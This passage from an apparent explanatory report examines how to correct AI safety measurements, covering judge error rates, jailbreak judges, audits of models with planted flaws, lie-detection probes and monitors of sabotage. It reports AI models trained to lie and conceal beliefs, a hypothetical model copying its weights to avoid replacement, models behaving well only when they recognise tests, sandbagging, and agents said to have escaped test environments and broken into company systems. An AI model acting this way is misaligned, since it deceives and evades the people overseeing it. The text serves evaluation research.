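Having people read only the transcripts the judge flags takes fewer human labels than the 500 that gave the useless interval. In this example, the judge flags 300 transcripts, and people would confirm about 103 of them. Dividing by the ceiling of 80% gives 128 bad transcripts, or 1.3% as before. Because people remove the false alarms, the floor no longer affects the estimate, and the interval shrinks to roughly 1.0% to 1.6% if the ceiling comes from 100 known-bad transcripts. This assumes that people can recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

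A result of zero flags from a judge is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The study's judge caught roughly 20% of the kinds of failure that people had found. If it also caught 20% of individual failures, zero flags in 1,000 transcripts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

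### Passing a safety threshold

A regulator may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the rate the judge measures. For a true limit of 1% and the judge above, the converted limit is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.8%.

They then lower the limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so that an unsafe model passes at most 5% of the time. With 10,000 judged transcripts, 500 known-good ones and 100 known-bad ones, their formula gives a limit of 1.7%. But the judge flags 2% of good transcripts, so a model that never misbehaved would usually fail. With 10,000 known-good transcripts instead of 500, the limit rises to 2.4%, and a safe model would pass. A developer who finds the test unfair can therefore fix it by collecting more human labels.

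Feng and colleagues also work out when the judge is worth using. If the judge is poor enough, testing the model on the small human-labelled set alone is more likely to clear a safe model.

### When the judge's errors change

All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the transcripts under test as on the labelled ones. Attacks on a model's safeguards can easily break this assumption. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, while three general language models had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 responses that are actually harmful, the classifier would flag about 117 as harmful, and the language model with the lowest recall would flag about 7.

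The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the harmful responses that the judge missed, so it is a poor correction for a judge with a recall of 0.06. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, so the precision measured on one attack may be wrong for another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) Four other judges averaged little better than chance on data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

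That is a harsh test, because responses that fooled one judge are likely to fool others. It also can't measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the ones it passed. But it does show why reported success rates climb when an attack makes many attempts and keeps the worst response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, so the floor for such an attack is 63% even on a model that always refuses.

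A judge can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the judge's headroom, c − f, separately for each model. On biology questions, one judge had a headroom of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, and the interval for Gemma 3 included zero. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison in one subject confidently favoured the wrong model. A safety team runs the same risk if it measures its judge's error rates on last year's model and reuses them for this year's.

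*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that an LLM judge can agree closely with human raters and still produce many false findings of a difference between systems.

Changing the definition of misbehaviour can change its measured rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a response as misaligned if its score is below 30, and checks whether thresholds from 10 to 50 put the models in the same order. This is a good check on the ranking, but every model's rate could double without changing the order. Because the rates can change with the threshold, a floor and ceiling measured at one threshold don't apply at another.

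### Audits of models with planted flaws

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a model is reassuring only if it would have found a flaw had there been one. Researchers test this by training flaws into models and checking whether auditors find them, which provides a positive control. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for an AI investigator to question. An investigator that guessed at random from the list of behaviours would be right 7% of the time. All the models have a flaw, so estimating the investigator's false alarm rate also requires clean models.

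The outcome of an audit can depend on how much access the auditors have. In an earlier auditing exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model didn't. But *AuditBench* found that a tool can produce accurate hypotheses about a flaw and still not help an investigator, because the investigator doesn't always use it well. The success rate of a tool on its own is therefore a bad estimate of the success rate of an audit that uses it.

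Suppose an audit finds 80% of planted flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models, and that 20% of new models have a serious flaw. If the audit finds nothing in a new model, the chance that it has a serious flaw falls from 20% to 5%. But if the audit catches only 30% of flaws that arise naturally, the chance falls only to about 16%. Most of the reassurance therefore depends on whether natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

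Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that many models trained to lie are really lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. They studied seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a fifth of the supposed lies aren't lies, a perfect detector will flag only 80% of them, and its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on supposed lies and its accuracy on honest replies, will be 0.90.

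They therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One reasons that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the models did more than recite the belief, they gave the gender models tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the belief in 60% to 78% of such cases.

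| Detector | Balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Balanced accuracy, models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because they had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning.

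Part of the drop comes from badly placed thresholds. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so it usually ranked lies above honest answers even though its verdicts were close to chance. These results also weren't a ceiling, since four months later Hollinsworth and colleagues reported success in the same kind of setting with more varied training data and larger probes. On the pair of models with identical denials, their best probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of about 0.95.

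Whether natural lies would be easier or harder to detect is an open question. Cooney and colleagues trained their lying models on transcripts from a model that had been told to lie, so the results may still resemble prompted lying. Better training can't remove another bias, which arises because researchers must be able to detect a planted lie somehow to confirm that it is a lie. The most deeply hidden kinds therefore never enter the test, and detection rates from planted flaws are probably too high for them.

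### Controls in research on scheming

*Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the apes too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and it urges researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

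A striking transcript is weak evidence until someone runs a control. Suppose a model that is about to be replaced copies its weights to another server in 10% of runs. If it does the same in 9% of runs in which nobody mentions a replacement, the behaviour has little to do with self-preservation. The 9% is the floor for the claim about motive, but it shouldn't be subtracted when estimating the danger, since a model that copies itself for no reason is also a problem.

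Some recent work includes controls of this kind. Cooney and colleagues ask each model about hidden behaviours it doesn't have as well as the one it does. In one of their tests for lying, Hollinsworth and colleagues remove the pressure to lie, change as little else as possible, and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looking for models that underperform on purpose compared the suspect models' probe scores with those of a harmless model.

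Another reply to the critics is that their criticism is out of date. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to agents that escaped their test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. These incidents show that models can do such things, but not how often or why they do them. The critics' advice is still good for studying those questions.

### Models that recognise tests

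A floor and a ceiling describe a test, but people want to know how a model will behave in deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises three quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate will be 0.5%. Correcting the judge's errors or repeating the test can't reveal the 2% rate, because even a flawless judge would give 0.5%.

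Researchers have therefore tried to detect the recognition itself with probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds one from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test, and the other as a user's request. The matching removes many shortcuts, but the prompts still differ in words such as "benchmark", which a text classifier could use to tell them apart.

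*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises a more serious doubt, which is that a probe for test recognition may be responding to layout, since benchmark questions usually look different from everyday requests. After controlling for format, the paper concludes that such probes can create false confidence and may systematically overestimate how well models understand their situation. It tested only linear probes on one small model, so larger models may well represent the difference between a test and real use in some other way. Even so, these probes need a floor, set by the score of a classifier given only the format.

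A better check on the evaluation is for a developer to replay real requests, with users' permission, and see whether the model misbehaves more often on them than on the artificial tests. Detecting rare misbehaviour this way would take a great many requests.

### Objections to normalised safety scores

A normalised score can make a dangerous system look safe when the ceiling is low. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of sabotage attempts, and the best possible monitor with the same information would catch 65%. With a floor of zero, the normalised score is 0.92, which looks good, but 40% of attempts still get through. The score is useful to engineers because it means they should stop improving the monitor and give it more information. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the system should look at the 40% miss rate.

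A low percentage can also represent many failures. At ten million conversations a day, a true rate of 1.3% means 130,000 bad conversations, and even a rate of 0.01% means 1,000. For harms serious enough that one case is too many, the number of confirmed cases matters more than any ratio, and a noise floor is useful mainly for estimating how many flags people will have to check.

Training a text classifier on saved transcripts costs very little, and so does counting how often a judge flags good transcripts once people have labelled them. Several hundred human labels are a modest expense for a company releasing a major model. Training new models with planted flaws costs much more, though auditors can reuse public ones. Most evaluators can't afford to retrain a whole large model to get a replicate, and few safety claims need one.

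### What developers report

Reporting practice lags well behind the methods. According to Fiedler, it has become common to publish a judge's raw output without a correction or an interval. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests for deception in software work, defines its main result as the share of responses that a judge labels deceptive. The judge was chosen by comparing three candidates with human labels, and those labels could also provide a floor and a ceiling for the rate.

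Outside evaluators often lack the access they need to measure the reference points. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't repeat its behaviour or run a control.

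California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition was too narrow to cover the breach. A rule requiring developers to publish a judge's error rates alongside every published rate of misbehaviour would involve far less access than an audit of the model. Developers could comply using transcripts they already have and a few days of human labelling.
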